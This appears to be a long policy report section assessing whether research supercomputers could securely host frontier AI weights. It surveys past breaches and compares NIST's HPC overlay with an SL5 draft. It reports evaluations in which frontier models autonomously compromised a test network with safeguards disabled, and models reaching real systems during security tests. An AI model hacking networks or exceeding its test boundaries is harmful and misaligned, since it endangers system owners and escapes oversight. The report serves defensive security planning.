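The mathematician James Davenport was incident commander when the attack reached the University of Bath's Balena machine, and his 2026 account describes the response almost hour by hour. Balena had no security incident plan of its own. The university was also about to hold its first online examinations, and the pandemic meant no IT staff were on campus.

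The warning reached Bath late on Monday evening in an email with an uninformative subject line, forwarded by Balena's manager, who was on paternity leave. Staff began working on it together 14 hours later, on Tuesday afternoon. They soon found that one of the accounts involved also gave access to Balena, and blocked connections from Balena to other sites. By Tuesday night they knew that someone had broken in, but saw no sign that the intruder had gained administrator access.

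On Wednesday morning Davenport found that the mail system was treating the team's messages about the incident as spam. That afternoon the system administrator concluded that the intruder had compromised Balena after all, and took it offline. The team later dated the start of the attack to 3 May, eight days before the warning.

The warnings had spread by chance. Jülich told the German office of Cray, ARCHER's manufacturer, which told Cray's British office, which told ARCHER's operators. The centers running Britain's regional supercomputers then shared what they knew mostly among themselves. Bath had a connection to that group, and Davenport says universities without one were much worse off.

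Balena was difficult to repair because it ran an old version of its operating system, Scientific Linux 6.9, and the company that had assembled it had gone out of business. The team tried to move to version 6.10 but had problems with the file system, which came from a different supplier. On 20 May the team decided to return the machine to service with an updated 6.9, and users returned two days later. Nobody on the team knew how the intruder had gained administrator access, so they could not be sure they had fixed the vulnerability.

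Davenport thinks the flaw was a zero-day, and says that people outside the classified world still had not learned what it was by June 2026. If he is right, faster updates would not have kept the intruder from taking over the machine. He also told the university's leadership that there was no evidence "either way" about whether the intruder had taken anything. In the same position, a center that held AI weights would have had to assume they had been stolen.

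### Mining, or a cover for something else

Early press reports gave the motive as cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital coins through large amounts of calculation and so makes supercomputers an obvious target. The reports drew on an advisory from the incident response team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research computing sites. The advisory described two incidents that "may or may not be correlated" (as quoted by SecurityWeek) and said that the attackers were using some of the machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Data Center Dynamics relayed the natural inference that, if so, the attackers were criminals after money and not spies.

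An Edinburgh University spokesman told The Block (*Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners*, 2020) that reports of cryptocurrency mining on ARCHER were incorrect, and that the university had found no sign of any effect on research or personal data. EGI (2020) later wrote only that mining software had affected facilities "in some instances". Davenport and others suspected that the mining was camouflage.

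More than one group was probably behind the break-ins. *A Wild Kobalos Appears* (M.Léveillé and Sanmillan, 2021) describes three campaigns against supercomputing centers between late 2019 and mid-2020, which the security company ESET identified by comparing findings with the response team at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and others. The earliest campaign used a program called Kobalos. Another mined cryptocurrency with its own set of tools. The third, the most widespread, left no evidence of its purpose. Some of the internet addresses behind the campaigns overlapped, but after months of work the investigators still could not say whether the campaigns were connected.

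The British break-ins seem to have been part of the widespread campaign. Cado Security tied them to the second of EGI's two incidents, and the tools that British centers found match those reported in that incident. This would explain why Edinburgh saw no mining. The logins in the second incident came from a university in Kraków and two networks in China, but the attackers had broken into those networks too, so the addresses don't show who they were.

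This evidence doesn't prove espionage. The intruders may have been collecting logins for later use, or the shutdowns may have interrupted them before they reached their goal. Cryptocurrency mining keeps processors busy and draws attention, whereas copying a file may leave little trace. The campaign with no visible purpose is therefore more worrying for a center that hosts frontier weights.

#### Kobalos

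Kobalos is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return to a machine, access its files and run any command. It can also turn the machine into a relay for reaching others, so that a victim sees traffic only from another victim. ESET found it on tens of machines, very few for such elaborate software. Many were supercomputers and university servers, and the other victims included an internet provider, a government system and a security software company. One of the supercomputers had almost a petabyte of storage, enough for hundreds of trillion-parameter models.

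Most of the infected machines that ESET examined also had an altered SSH program that recorded passwords, a technique Stakkato had used 16 years earlier. M.Léveillé and Sanmillan did not observe how the operators first gained administrator access. They thought the operators had more likely exploited a known flaw than a zero-day, because some of the machines ran old or unsupported software. They found no evidence of the operators' purpose, and most of the supercomputing centers had kept too few records to reconstruct what happened.

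### From a teenager to a state

A state could probably enter any center that a teenager could, and more easily, because it has everything Stakkato had, along with more people, more time and flaws that nobody else knows about. Stakkato roughly matches the lone capable attacker that SL2 on RAND's scale is meant to stop. His campaign lasted longer than RAND assumes for such an attacker, but he spread it over a thousand sites.

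The large number of victims makes each site look weaker than it was. Stakkato could break into whichever sites were vulnerable, but an attacker who wants a particular file must break into the site that holds it. An intruder with a 10% chance at each of 10,000 sites would get into about 1,000 of them, even though any given site would probably keep him out. A better measure comes from the University of Minnesota, where investigators watched an intruder for two days in May 2004. He tried more than 100 locations and gained full control of more than 50. About half of his targets kept him from gaining full control during those two days, but a state could return to them with better tools.

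These centers were also not trying to protect anything like frontier weights. Davenport's rule was to keep sensitive data off Balena, and San Diego existed to serve several thousand users, most of them at other institutions. A university that kept weights on a separate network, with no route in from ordinary accounts, would not face the same chain of stolen logins. The break-ins are strong evidence against putting weights on a general-purpose supercomputer, whether at a university or on the open side of a national laboratory. They are much weaker evidence about a purpose-built enclave on the same campus, and almost no evidence about classified systems, which an attacker cannot reach with a login stolen over the internet.

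The centers look weakest against a state attacker when it comes to detection. It took a large investigation to find Stakkato, even though he sent his victims insulting messages and posted his own screen online. In 2020 Bath learned of its intruder from outsiders, more than a week after the break-in. State hackers have also broken into universities and national laboratories, and they have more reason to avoid being noticed.

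### What has changed since

The most useful change is multi-factor login, which NIST's guide now recommends. After 2004, San Diego required it for administrators, but Singer thought it too expensive for everyone else. A second factor weakens the mechanism behind all these cases, because a password recorded at one center is no longer enough to log in at the next. ESET recommends a second factor against Kobalos for that reason.

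A second authentication factor does not stop an intruder who already controls the machine a user is working on. Schechter and colleagues pointed out that such an intruder can use a connection while its owner is logged in, without stealing a password. A second factor also does not prevent a genuine user, or someone sitting at a genuine user's computer, from exploiting a flaw to become an administrator.

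Updating has become easier at some centers. Balena's staff could update it only about once a year, because jobs ran for up to a week and emptying the machine took at least as long. Its replacement has two sets of front-end machines, so staff can work on one while the other stays in service. Easier updating would have helped against Stakkato, who relied on old flaws. A center facing an unknown flaw, like the one Davenport suspects, needs protection that still works after an intruder has become an administrator, but an administrator on a shared supercomputer can usually read everyone's files.

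## State hacking of universities and national laboratories

State hackers have usually entered universities and national laboratories through a deceptive email or a flaw in ordinary office software. In the cases that have become public, they mostly took email, documents and library material, and few seem to have reached a supercomputer. This may be because supercomputers, until recently, held little that a spy couldn't get more easily from a scientist's mailbox, rather than because they are well defended.

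### The Mabna Institute

The largest known state campaign against universities is Iranian. In March 2018 the US Justice Department charged nine people linked to the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company, with breaking into 144 American universities and 176 in other countries. Prosecutors say the company worked for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. In August 2026 they charged eight more people and described a broader network that also hacked for other Iranian government and university clients, according to Defense One (2026).

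Kerr (2018) describes how the hackers sent professors phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up a password) customized for each recipient. JNS, a news agency, reports that they targeted more than 100,000 accounts between 2013 and the end of 2017 and got into about 8,000. They allegedly took at least 31.5 terabytes of journals, theses and electronic books. The FBI uncovered the campaign partly through reports from victims. These remain accusations, and the Justice Department cautioned when it announced the first charges that an indictment is not a finding of guilt.

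The stolen data would take up as much space as 15 two-terabyte models, but it came from more than 300 universities over about five years, an average of less than 100 gigabytes each. Much of it was library material that thousands of people could already read. The emails' 8% success rate is more worrying for a host. At that rate, a center with 400 users, the size of Bath's Balena, would lose about 32 passwords. A second login factor would make many of those useless.

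### Chinese groups and stolen research

American prosecutors have also charged Chinese hackers with stealing university research. In July 2020 they indicted Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, who had allegedly hacked for more than ten years, sometimes for profit and sometimes for China's Ministry of State Security. The pair mostly exploited known but unpatched flaws in web servers, and took terabytes of data. Investigators first noticed them on computers at Hanford, an Energy Department site in Washington State that once made plutonium for nuclear weapons.

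A July 2021 indictment accuses three officers of the same ministry and a hacker of breaking into companies, universities and government bodies between 2011 and 2018. They allegedly used phishing emails to get in and stole research that included work on Ebola and HIV. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* attributes a more recent campaign to a group that analysts call UNC6508.

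### The Energy Department and its laboratories

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has had at least two serious intrusions. In the first, which began in October 2007, attackers sent about 1,100 phishing emails (CIO Insight's *Phishing Attack Hits National Labs*). They may have taken the names, Social Security numbers and birth dates of people who had visited the laboratory between 1990 and 2004. Oak Ridge contacted around 12,000 of them, according to Dark Reading's *DOE Lab Break-in May Be Tip of the Iceberg*, which also relays a report that the attackers might be in China. The laboratory did not believe the attackers had stolen anything classified, but a list of outside visitors is still useful to an intelligence service because it shows whom to approach or impersonate.

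The 2011 attack is better documented. On 7 April, emails posing as messages from the personnel department reached about 530 employees. Softpedia's *IE 0 Day Exploited to Infect Oak Ridge National Laboratory Computers* reports that 57 people clicked the link, which led to a page exploiting a zero-day in Internet Explorer. Only two computers were infected. On 11 April administrators noticed data leaving the network and cleaned up the affected system, but four days later the same malware became active on several other servers, according to The Hacker News (2011). The laboratory then cut off its own internet access and was still offline ten days later, as eWeek reported.

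The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* says attackers stole about one gigabyte of data and lists China as the suspected sponsor, though a laboratory spokesperson said at the time that the source of the attack was unknown. Threatpost reported that the attackers targeted business systems and that Jaguar, then one of the world's fastest computers, appeared unaffected.

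The case is fairly encouraging about detection. Staff caught the theft within days because they noticed a data flow roughly 2,000 times smaller than a two-terabyte model. But they were watching an office network, where large outgoing transfers are much rarer than on a research supercomputer.

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service reached the Energy Department by hiding malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds. Thousands of organizations installed those updates from March onward. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December while investigating a theft of its own tools. The Energy Department said that the malware had reached only its business networks. Unlike in the Stakkato break-ins, installing updates promptly made an organization more exposed.

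In the summer of 2022, another Russian group, known as Cold River, made fake login pages for the Brookhaven, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore laboratories and emailed nuclear scientists there to try to get their passwords. Reuters uncovered the attempt from internet records but could not determine whether it had worked.

#### SharePoint, July 2025

In July 2025, attackers exploited two zero-days in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, in the version that organizations run on their own servers. Their victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. A department spokesman confirmed the breach and said the attacks on the department began on 18 July (Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025)). Windows Central's *US agency overseeing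 nuclear weapons breached in Microsoft SharePoint attack* lists universities among the other victims.

Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been exploiting SharePoint flaws since as early as 7 July and that it was still investigating other attackers (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). China is therefore the likely source of the NNSA breach, but Microsoft's finding covers a campaign with hundreds of victims and doesn't establish who was responsible for that breach.

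Claims about what the intruders took call for the same caution. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) quotes an unnamed person who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised. That was on 23 July, five days after the attacks on the department began, and investigators were unlikely to have finished looking.

#### QTFY, 2018 to 2026

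In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) seized internet domains used by QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group that worked for a company in Nanjing. The group's victims included the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Senate. The published list names the Energy Department as a whole, so it is unclear whether the group reached any of the department's laboratories.

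QTFY's tools scanned the internet for vulnerable devices such as home routers and security cameras, infected them, and passed the group's traffic through them. An attack could appear to come from an address near the victim, so blocking foreign addresses would do little to protect a computing center. Greig (2026), in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*, reports that the company sold stolen data and hacking services to China's military and intelligence agencies, and also had customers outside the government. If a contractor like this stole a model's weights, several buyers might get them.

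Kapko (2026) reports in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* that the tools let the attackers into sensitive networks undetected for more than eight years. But not every intrusion went undetected, since the FBI investigated one attempt at NASA in 2019 and traced it to China. Investigators knew about the group for years before they shut down its tools.

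### Universities and supercomputers in China and Japan

China makes similar accusations against the United States. In September 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center said that the US National Security Agency had broken into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and military research. The university had reported phishing emails that June. Chinese investigators said they had found 41 hacking tools and that the intruders had taken data on how the university's network was set up and run. The American government has not confirmed the operation, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, but American intelligence probably does target universities of this kind.

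The closest parallel to a theft of weights may be the alleged breach of China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients. In early 2026 a hacker offered to sell what was supposedly more than 10 petabytes of the center's data, including classified defense documents and missile designs. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* (Yee) reports that experts believe the data came from the center. *10 petabytes of sensitive data stolen from China's National Supercomputing Center* (Tom's Hardware) describes the incident as unverified. The seller's motive appears to be money, and no state is known to be involved.

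According to Hacklido, the hacker claimed to have entered through a compromised remote-access connection and copied data for six months without the operators noticing. Copying the claimed 10 petabytes in that time would require an average of about 5 gigabits per second. At that speed, copying a two-terabyte model would take 53 minutes. The claimed total may well be exaggerated, but even a far smaller theft would have been large enough to include a frontier model. If the documents are genuine, the center also allowed secret military work on a machine shared by thousands of clients.

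Fugaku, Japan's most powerful supercomputer, had a suspected breach in November 2026. Someone installed unauthorized software and may have stolen the names, email addresses and other details of more than 4,000 users, according to *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* (Haslam, 2026). A state may or may not have been responsible, but a list of a supercomputer's users would be valuable to one for the same reason as Oak Ridge's visitor records.

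### Classified networks and missing cases

None of the intrusions at American institutions described here is known to have reached a classified network. That supports keeping weights on such a network, but classified systems have also been breached. In 2008 malware on a USB drive got into the US military's classified networks, and the Defense Department waited two years to describe the incident publicly.

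Universities have less reason to keep a breach secret, and often have a legal duty to tell the people affected. Public reports therefore probably overrepresent breaches of unclassified systems, although those systems are also easier to attack. Statements that nothing classified was lost usually come from the victim soon after the breach, and mean only that nobody had found such a loss by then.

The known operations are also a biased sample because most of them gave investigators something to notice. The Mabna hackers wrote to 100,000 professors, the Oak Ridge malware set off an alarm by sending out data, and the SolarWinds attackers stole from a company that specializes in finding hackers. A state that copied one file from one host and ran the model quietly on its own computers might never leave a similar clue. The number of known thefts is therefore a poor guide to how many have happened.

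### How AI lowers the cost of an attempt

RAND's scale ranks attackers by people, time and money because these have limited what attackers could try. AI agents that find flaws, write tools and move through a network on their own reduce the need for people.

A simple calculation shows why this matters to a host. An attack is worth attempting when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what the weights are worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of the attempt, including the risk of exposure. Suppose the weights are worth $100 million. If an attempt costs $1 million, the attacker needs a chance above 1%. If it costs $10,000, a chance of 0.01% is enough. A center that was once not worth a skilled team's time then becomes worth trying, and trying again after each failure.

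Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than it changes their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Defenders can use AI too, and software makers have issued fixes at record rates. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). At a supercomputing center, for example, a defender's agent that crashes a machine may destroy a week of other people's calculations, while an attacker whose agent does so has wasted only a little money.

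State-linked hackers appear to be using AI tools already. Researchers suspect that a China-linked hacker who stole thousands of documents over several months used language models to build custom tools (Jones (2026), *China-nexus actor steals thousands of documents in monthslong exploitation campaign*). In December 2026, American officials said they believed attackers had used an AI framework called ARTEX in recent intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture (Bosch (2026), *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*). Those agencies run everything from public websites to top-secret systems, so knowing which agencies were breached does not show how sensitive the breached systems were.

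### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured what such an attack might cost. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated network without human help.

Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it contains no weak route planted for the models to find. The results below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

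| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the AI Security Institute had not seen in its test networks before. Only in April had the institute reported the first model to complete a much easier network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts.

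Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though it did not give them any passwords. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

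The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. A state would have to get around those safeguards or use another model. It could train its own or wait for a model with downloadable weights to catch up. In 2025 such models were six to ten months behind in hacking skill. The AI Security Institute later found smaller gaps, but cautioned that downloadable models might not match the latest jumps. A state could also get an unrestricted model by stealing frontier weights, so a successful theft from one host could make the next theft easier.

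### Zero Energy and a real computing center

Some of these conditions matter less at a research computing center than at a company. The setup error put the models roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. At a center with hundreds of remote users, one stolen login provides that foothold, along with a working account, which the models did not have. The absence of defenders is also fairly realistic. At Bath in 2020, staff first worked together on the first warning 14 hours after it came, a delay nearly as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

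Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. The MIT study found many unprotected SSH keys at research computing centers.

Better-defended targets are still harder to hack. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated Elite. A well-defended enclave should resemble the hardest challenges more than it resembles a typical office network. These results are for GPT-6 Astra, however, and GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger.

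On the day the institute published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organizations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)). A center that can update its machine only about once a year, as Bath did with Balena, cannot install fixes that quickly, but it could move the weights to a small separate system that its staff can update at any time.

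Zero Energy did not test whether a model can copy out terabytes unnoticed, get past a tight cap on outgoing data, or cross an air gap. To reach a system with no outside connection, a state still has to tamper with a delivery, recruit an insider, or send someone into the building. AI may help plan such an operation, but a failed attempt can't be repeated for $168, and the people who carry it out can still be caught.

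## How the security standard for research computing compares with the standard for frontier weights

NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234), released in final form on 4 May 2026, lists the safeguards that a research supercomputer should have. Like the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, it is an overlay on the SP 800-53 catalogue, so the two documents share control numbers and can be compared directly.

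Seventeen people wrote the overlay (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), mostly from organizations that run research computing systems. Six work at the Energy Department's laboratories (Argonne, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) and three at the universities of Arkansas and Florida and the Ohio Supercomputer Center. The others come from NIST, NASA, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Defense Department's supercomputing program. The overlay therefore reflects what operators think they can do without crippling their systems.

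Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) circulated a draft for comment under the same title. It has the same baseline and the same number of adapted controls as the final version. The details of individual controls below come from the draft, and the final wording may differ.

### What the overlay contains

NIST sets low, moderate and high baselines of security controls, according to how much harm a breach would do. The moderate baseline is for serious harm and the high one for severe or catastrophic harm. The supercomputer overlay consists of the moderate baseline's 287 controls plus a limit on how many sessions an account can have open at once. Of these 288 controls, 60 have extra guidance or explanation for supercomputers, often separately for each of the four zones, and the other 228 apply unchanged.

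Guo and colleagues chose the moderate baseline because it suits a wide range of systems. The complete SL5 standard will be stricter even before anyone adapts a control, because it will start from the Defense Department's rules for classified cloud systems, which include the high baseline for federal cloud services. The high baseline is meant to prevent the kind of harm that the theft of a frontier model could plausibly do.

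Some of the supercomputer guidance is strict. Everyone needs a second login factor to enter the system and again to switch to another identity inside it. Only administrators may log in to the management and storage machines. A center must also clear an accelerator's memory before the next user gets it. As an example of the risk, RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw revealed in January 2024 that let one program read another's data, possibly including model weights, from a graphics processor's memory.

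A university can adopt or ignore the overlay because NIST's guidelines are voluntary outside the federal government. The guidelines matter more for a national laboratory's unclassified machines, which serve a federal agency.

### The two overlays side by side

The standard for research computing is a minimum for ordinary research machines, while the standard for frontier weights is a preliminary draft meant to protect against the world's strongest attackers. A host that wanted only SL3 would have to close part of the gap.

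| Control | Supercomputer overlay (2025 draft) | SL5 draft (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software only, CM-7(5) | A center may let users run their own programs | Only tested and signed code runs near the weights |
| Encryption in transit, SC-8(1) | Required for outside connections, but not always feasible between nodes | Required between accelerators and between buildings |
| Outside connections, SC-7 | Standard control, unchanged: monitored gateways | No outside connections |
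| Repeated login, IA-11 | Often waived for users, enforced for administrators | No entry yet |
| Patching, SI-2 | Deadlines may need to allow for long jobs and vendors' schedules | No entry yet |
| Malware scanning, SI-3 | A center may reduce it where it slows the machine | Also covers hostile content in prompts and training data |
| Staff screening, PS-3 | Standard control, unchanged: the center decides what to check | Detailed background disclosure, repeated every 13 to 18 months |

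The draft leaves routine measures such as logins and patches to the baseline it will build on, so the two empty entries do not mean that SL5 would be lax about them.

The larger difference is in controls that the supercomputer overlay leaves out. Of the 43 controls with entries in the SL5 draft, 28 are not among the overlay's 288. One is SC-7(10), the control against exfiltration, under which the SL5 draft sets its physical cap on outgoing data. Others require two-person approval for sensitive operations and shielding to prevent eavesdropping on equipment's radio signals. A center could meet every control in the overlay without limiting how much data a user downloads.

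The overlay adds no guidance on personnel, supply chains or incident response, and its only physical adaptations concern emergency power and water damage. Some controls need no adaptation because, like background checks, they work the same way for any type of computer. The relaxations that matter for weights come from features specific to supercomputers, and some would be easier to remove than others.

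### Users' own programs

Under the ordinary form of CM-7(5), the operator lists the approved programs and the machine runs only those. This is hard to apply to a research machine, whose purpose is to let scientists write and run new programs. A student may change an analysis script ten times in an afternoon, and somebody would have to approve each version as a new program. Guo and colleagues wrote in the draft that the list "would need to be updated continuously to track user actions."

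They suggest other safeguards instead: users' programs should run without administrator rights, projects should be kept separate, and users should be unable to log in to the storage servers. These measures help protect users from one another, but they do much less to protect a file that a user's program has permission to open. Shared storage typically appears on compute nodes as an ordinary folder, so a program that can load the weights from it can also copy them.

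This can happen even when the researcher is loyal. RAND describes how an attacker replaced one component of an early test version of PyTorch, the popular machine-learning software, with a malicious package that extracted sensitive data from the systems it infected. An approval process with careful testing might catch such a package, but a center that lets users install what they like depends on them to catch it.

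The SL5 draft allows experiments with unreviewed code outside the weight enclaves, in confined machines with limited privileges. However, researchers who study a model's internals need to work inside the enclaves.

Hardware alone cannot remove this relaxation. Newer accelerators could enforce an approved list by refusing to run unsigned code, but the signature is useful only if someone has reviewed the code carefully. Somebody still has to read the student's ten scripts, or give the student a fixed set of tools that makes most of them unnecessary.

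### Traffic between nodes

A model too large for one node is split across several, which exchange intermediate results many times for each word the model produces, and every node waits for the slowest exchange. Encrypting this traffic in software on the main processors would delay each exchange and leave the processors less time for calculation. It would also undo the speed that nodes gain by reading each other's memory directly.

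Guo and colleagues therefore accept a private network with no route to the outside as a substitute for encryption. This is adequate against someone listening on the internet but weak against an intruder who has taken over a node or a technician who has attached a device to a cable. The weights may cross this network unencrypted whenever a job loads the model, because some storage systems encrypt data only on disk.

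This is the relaxation that new hardware is most likely to remove. The draft predicted that internal encryption would become feasible as hardware and software improved. *HPC STX Outbrief* (Lee, 2025), a set of slides by a co-author of the overlay, summarizes a September 2025 meeting of about 60 government supercomputer security specialists from some 15 organizations. They reported a trend toward encrypting data in transit with dedicated hardware, which spares the main processors.

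A network card that encrypts traffic would satisfy the ordinary control but not the SL5 version, which requires the accelerator itself to encrypt the traffic. An intruder who controls the computer could read the data before it reached the card.

### The connection to the outside

Both documents include SC-7, the control on a system's boundary. Its standard form requires an operator to connect to outside networks only through monitored gateways. The supercomputer overlay does not change this text, but it relaxes AC-4, a related control on the flow of information, because research data sets are so large. A firewall that examined every packet could severely slow a transfer of many terabytes, so a center may instead inspect a copy of the traffic while the original passes through uninterrupted.

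This arrangement cannot recover data that has already left, so the monitoring system would have to flag the transfer, and somebody would have to understand the alert and cut the connection, within the 13 minutes it takes to transfer a two-terabyte model at 20 gigabits per second. The thief can also encrypt the file first, so inspection would show only a large encrypted transfer like many others at a research center. Guo and colleagues warn in the draft that the normal traffic to and from a supercomputer can overwhelm standard monitoring tools.

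Faster inspection hardware would let a center examine the original traffic with less slowdown, but the center still couldn't read encrypted files. Moving the weights to a separate system with a slow, capped connection would help more, and any center could buy the technology for that today.

### Long sessions and late patches

Control IA-11 requires users to prove their identity again after a set time or event. Guo and colleagues note in the draft that supercomputer operators often set this time "to infinity." A scientist may spend hours debugging a program or examining a simulation on screen, and would lose their place in the queue if the interactive job ended. On the compute nodes, a new login request could stop an unattended calculation. Guo and colleagues still expect administrators to reauthenticate as normal.

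If sessions have no time limit, an intruder who takes over a user's open session can keep access indefinitely, even if login requires a second factor. The engineering case for unlimited sessions is fairly weak, because free programs such as tmux, which the draft recommends, keep a job running after its owner disconnects. A center could end idle sessions every night without buying new hardware or stopping most of the jobs those sessions started, although large file transfers might need an exception.

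Patching (SI-2) is harder. Supercomputers depend on software from several vendors, who must each release a fix and check that it works with the others' products. Jobs on the compute and storage systems can run longer than the normal deadline for installing a patch. Few centers can afford a test machine with the same size and special hardware, so a fix that worked on a small copy may fail on the full system.

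Administrators can reduce the delay with rolling upgrades, in which each node gets the new software when its current job ends. The draft mentions scheduling such upgrades like any other job. But a node running a week-long job may still wait a week.

The other option is to stop the job, and the draft contains an argument for it. Guo and colleagues let centers do without emergency power for the compute nodes because a job that loses power can restart without affecting the correctness of its result. A job that an administrator stops to install an urgent fix can restart in the same way. The center would lose computing time and perhaps some goodwill among its users. A host could decide in advance that certain flaws justify stopping everything, and that decision would be easier for a small system that holds only the model.

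### Scanning, logging and backups

Malware scanning is difficult at research computing centers because they store so much data. At 10 gigabytes per second, a full scan of 10 petabytes would take about 12 days. The scan would compete with users' jobs the whole time, and many files would change before it ended. Scanning a two-terabyte model at the same rate would take 200 seconds. Data volume is therefore a good reason to relax SI-3 on a general-purpose machine, but not on a system that stores little besides the weights.

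Guo and colleagues prefer to watch programs as they run, and they expect users' own computers to scan files before sending them. That is reasonable for employees, whose employer manages their laptops. But a visiting researcher's laptop belongs to another institution, and the center may know nothing about its condition. Even on a managed laptop, a scanner that looks for known malware will probably miss a program that a state wrote for a single theft.

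The guidance on logging is even less suited to protecting weights. Thousands of nodes can record the same event at once, so the draft lets centers drop some events to preserve performance. It gives detailed logs the highest priority in the management zone, then the access zone, and last the storage and computing zones. This order makes sense for most attacks, because an intruder who controls the management machines controls everything. But a thief after weights will read them from storage, probably through a compute node, and a center is most likely to have dropped the records from those zones. After the Kobalos intrusions, most of the affected centers could not reconstruct what had happened because their records were poor.

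Better tools may help, such as the programs mentioned in Lee's slides that record detailed activity inside the operating system. The overhead of ordinary audit logging still depends on which jobs are running.

Following the draft's advice on backups could make theft easier. The draft recommends that centers keep copies of critical project data at a second site. If the weights are in a directory that gets backed up, the system will create another copy, possibly with weaker protection. RAND lists such copies as an attack vector and cites Uber, where attackers exploited backups of user databases in a less secure environment. A host would have to exclude the weights from routine backups and fetch a new copy from the developer after a failure.

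### An estimate of the security level

A center that met the whole supercomputer overlay would probably be at SL2 on RAND's scale, with some elements of SL3. This estimate is based on comparing the overlay with the measures RAND lists for SL3.

| SL3 measure | What the supercomputer overlay provides |
|---|---|
| Weights on dedicated, centrally managed machines | Not required |
| Nobody can read the weights file directly | Users with permission can read files through shared storage |
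| Tight limits on what users can run or take out, or an isolated network | Not required |
| Two independent layers of defense | Partly, through the separation of zones |
| A security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff | No minimum size |
| Federal rules for contractors, SP 800-171 | Largely, because they derive from the same moderate baseline |

The overlay's second login factor, restricted management zone and regular checks for flaws should stop most of the lone, low-budget attackers that SL2 is meant to stop. SL3 is also meant to stop insiders with real access, and the overlay falls far short of that for weights because anyone with permission to load the model could copy it.

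The parallel scale for research secrets by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gives a rough check on this estimate. Its first two levels cover security hygiene, and its third includes network segmentation and formal insider-threat programs. A supercomputer with separate zones has some network segmentation. The comparison is loose, because a secret short enough to pass on in conversation needs different protection from a file of several terabytes.

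The estimate could be too generous in 2026. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra against the Zero Energy test network cost $168, so an SL2 attacker's $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. That test was easier than a real attack, but a budget that bought one person's work in 2024 may now buy considerably more. A center could have every measure appropriate to SL2 and still fail to stop some of the attackers that SL2 once described.

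The estimate is perhaps half a level higher for the unclassified side of a national laboratory, which follows the same overlay but has site guards and more security staff than a university. Following the overlay alone would not bring either kind of facility close to SL4, the level for defending against a state's standard operations. The estimate does not cover classified systems, which follow other rules.

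### How many centers meet the overlay

These estimates assume that a center has put all 288 controls in place, and the cases from 2020 show that some centers were far from doing so. The moderate baseline includes an incident response plan, which Bath's Balena machine lacked when intruders broke in. It also includes a control on unsupported components, and ESET found outdated or unsupported systems among the victims of Kobalos. Balena was a British machine and did not have to follow American guidelines, but small staffs and aging software are not unique to Britain.

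Lee's slides are more recent and cover organizations that are probably better funded than most universities. The Energy Department's assessors were testing supercomputing sites with simulated attacks, and the sites were sharing what they learned. One slide states that supercomputing "is no longer out of scope," which suggests that security programs had often excluded these machines. The specialists were also still asking vendors for fairly basic features. They wanted schedulers and file systems to fully support SELinux, a Linux feature that restricts what each program can do, and government-approved encryption modes that were workable on supercomputers.

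Slides from one meeting suggest that in late 2025 even some federal sites could not buy everything they needed to apply ordinary government security to a supercomputer, but they can't show what share of centers meets the baseline. The final overlay is only seven months old, and a center that began work on it in May 2026 may well not have finished.

### The overlay as a floor

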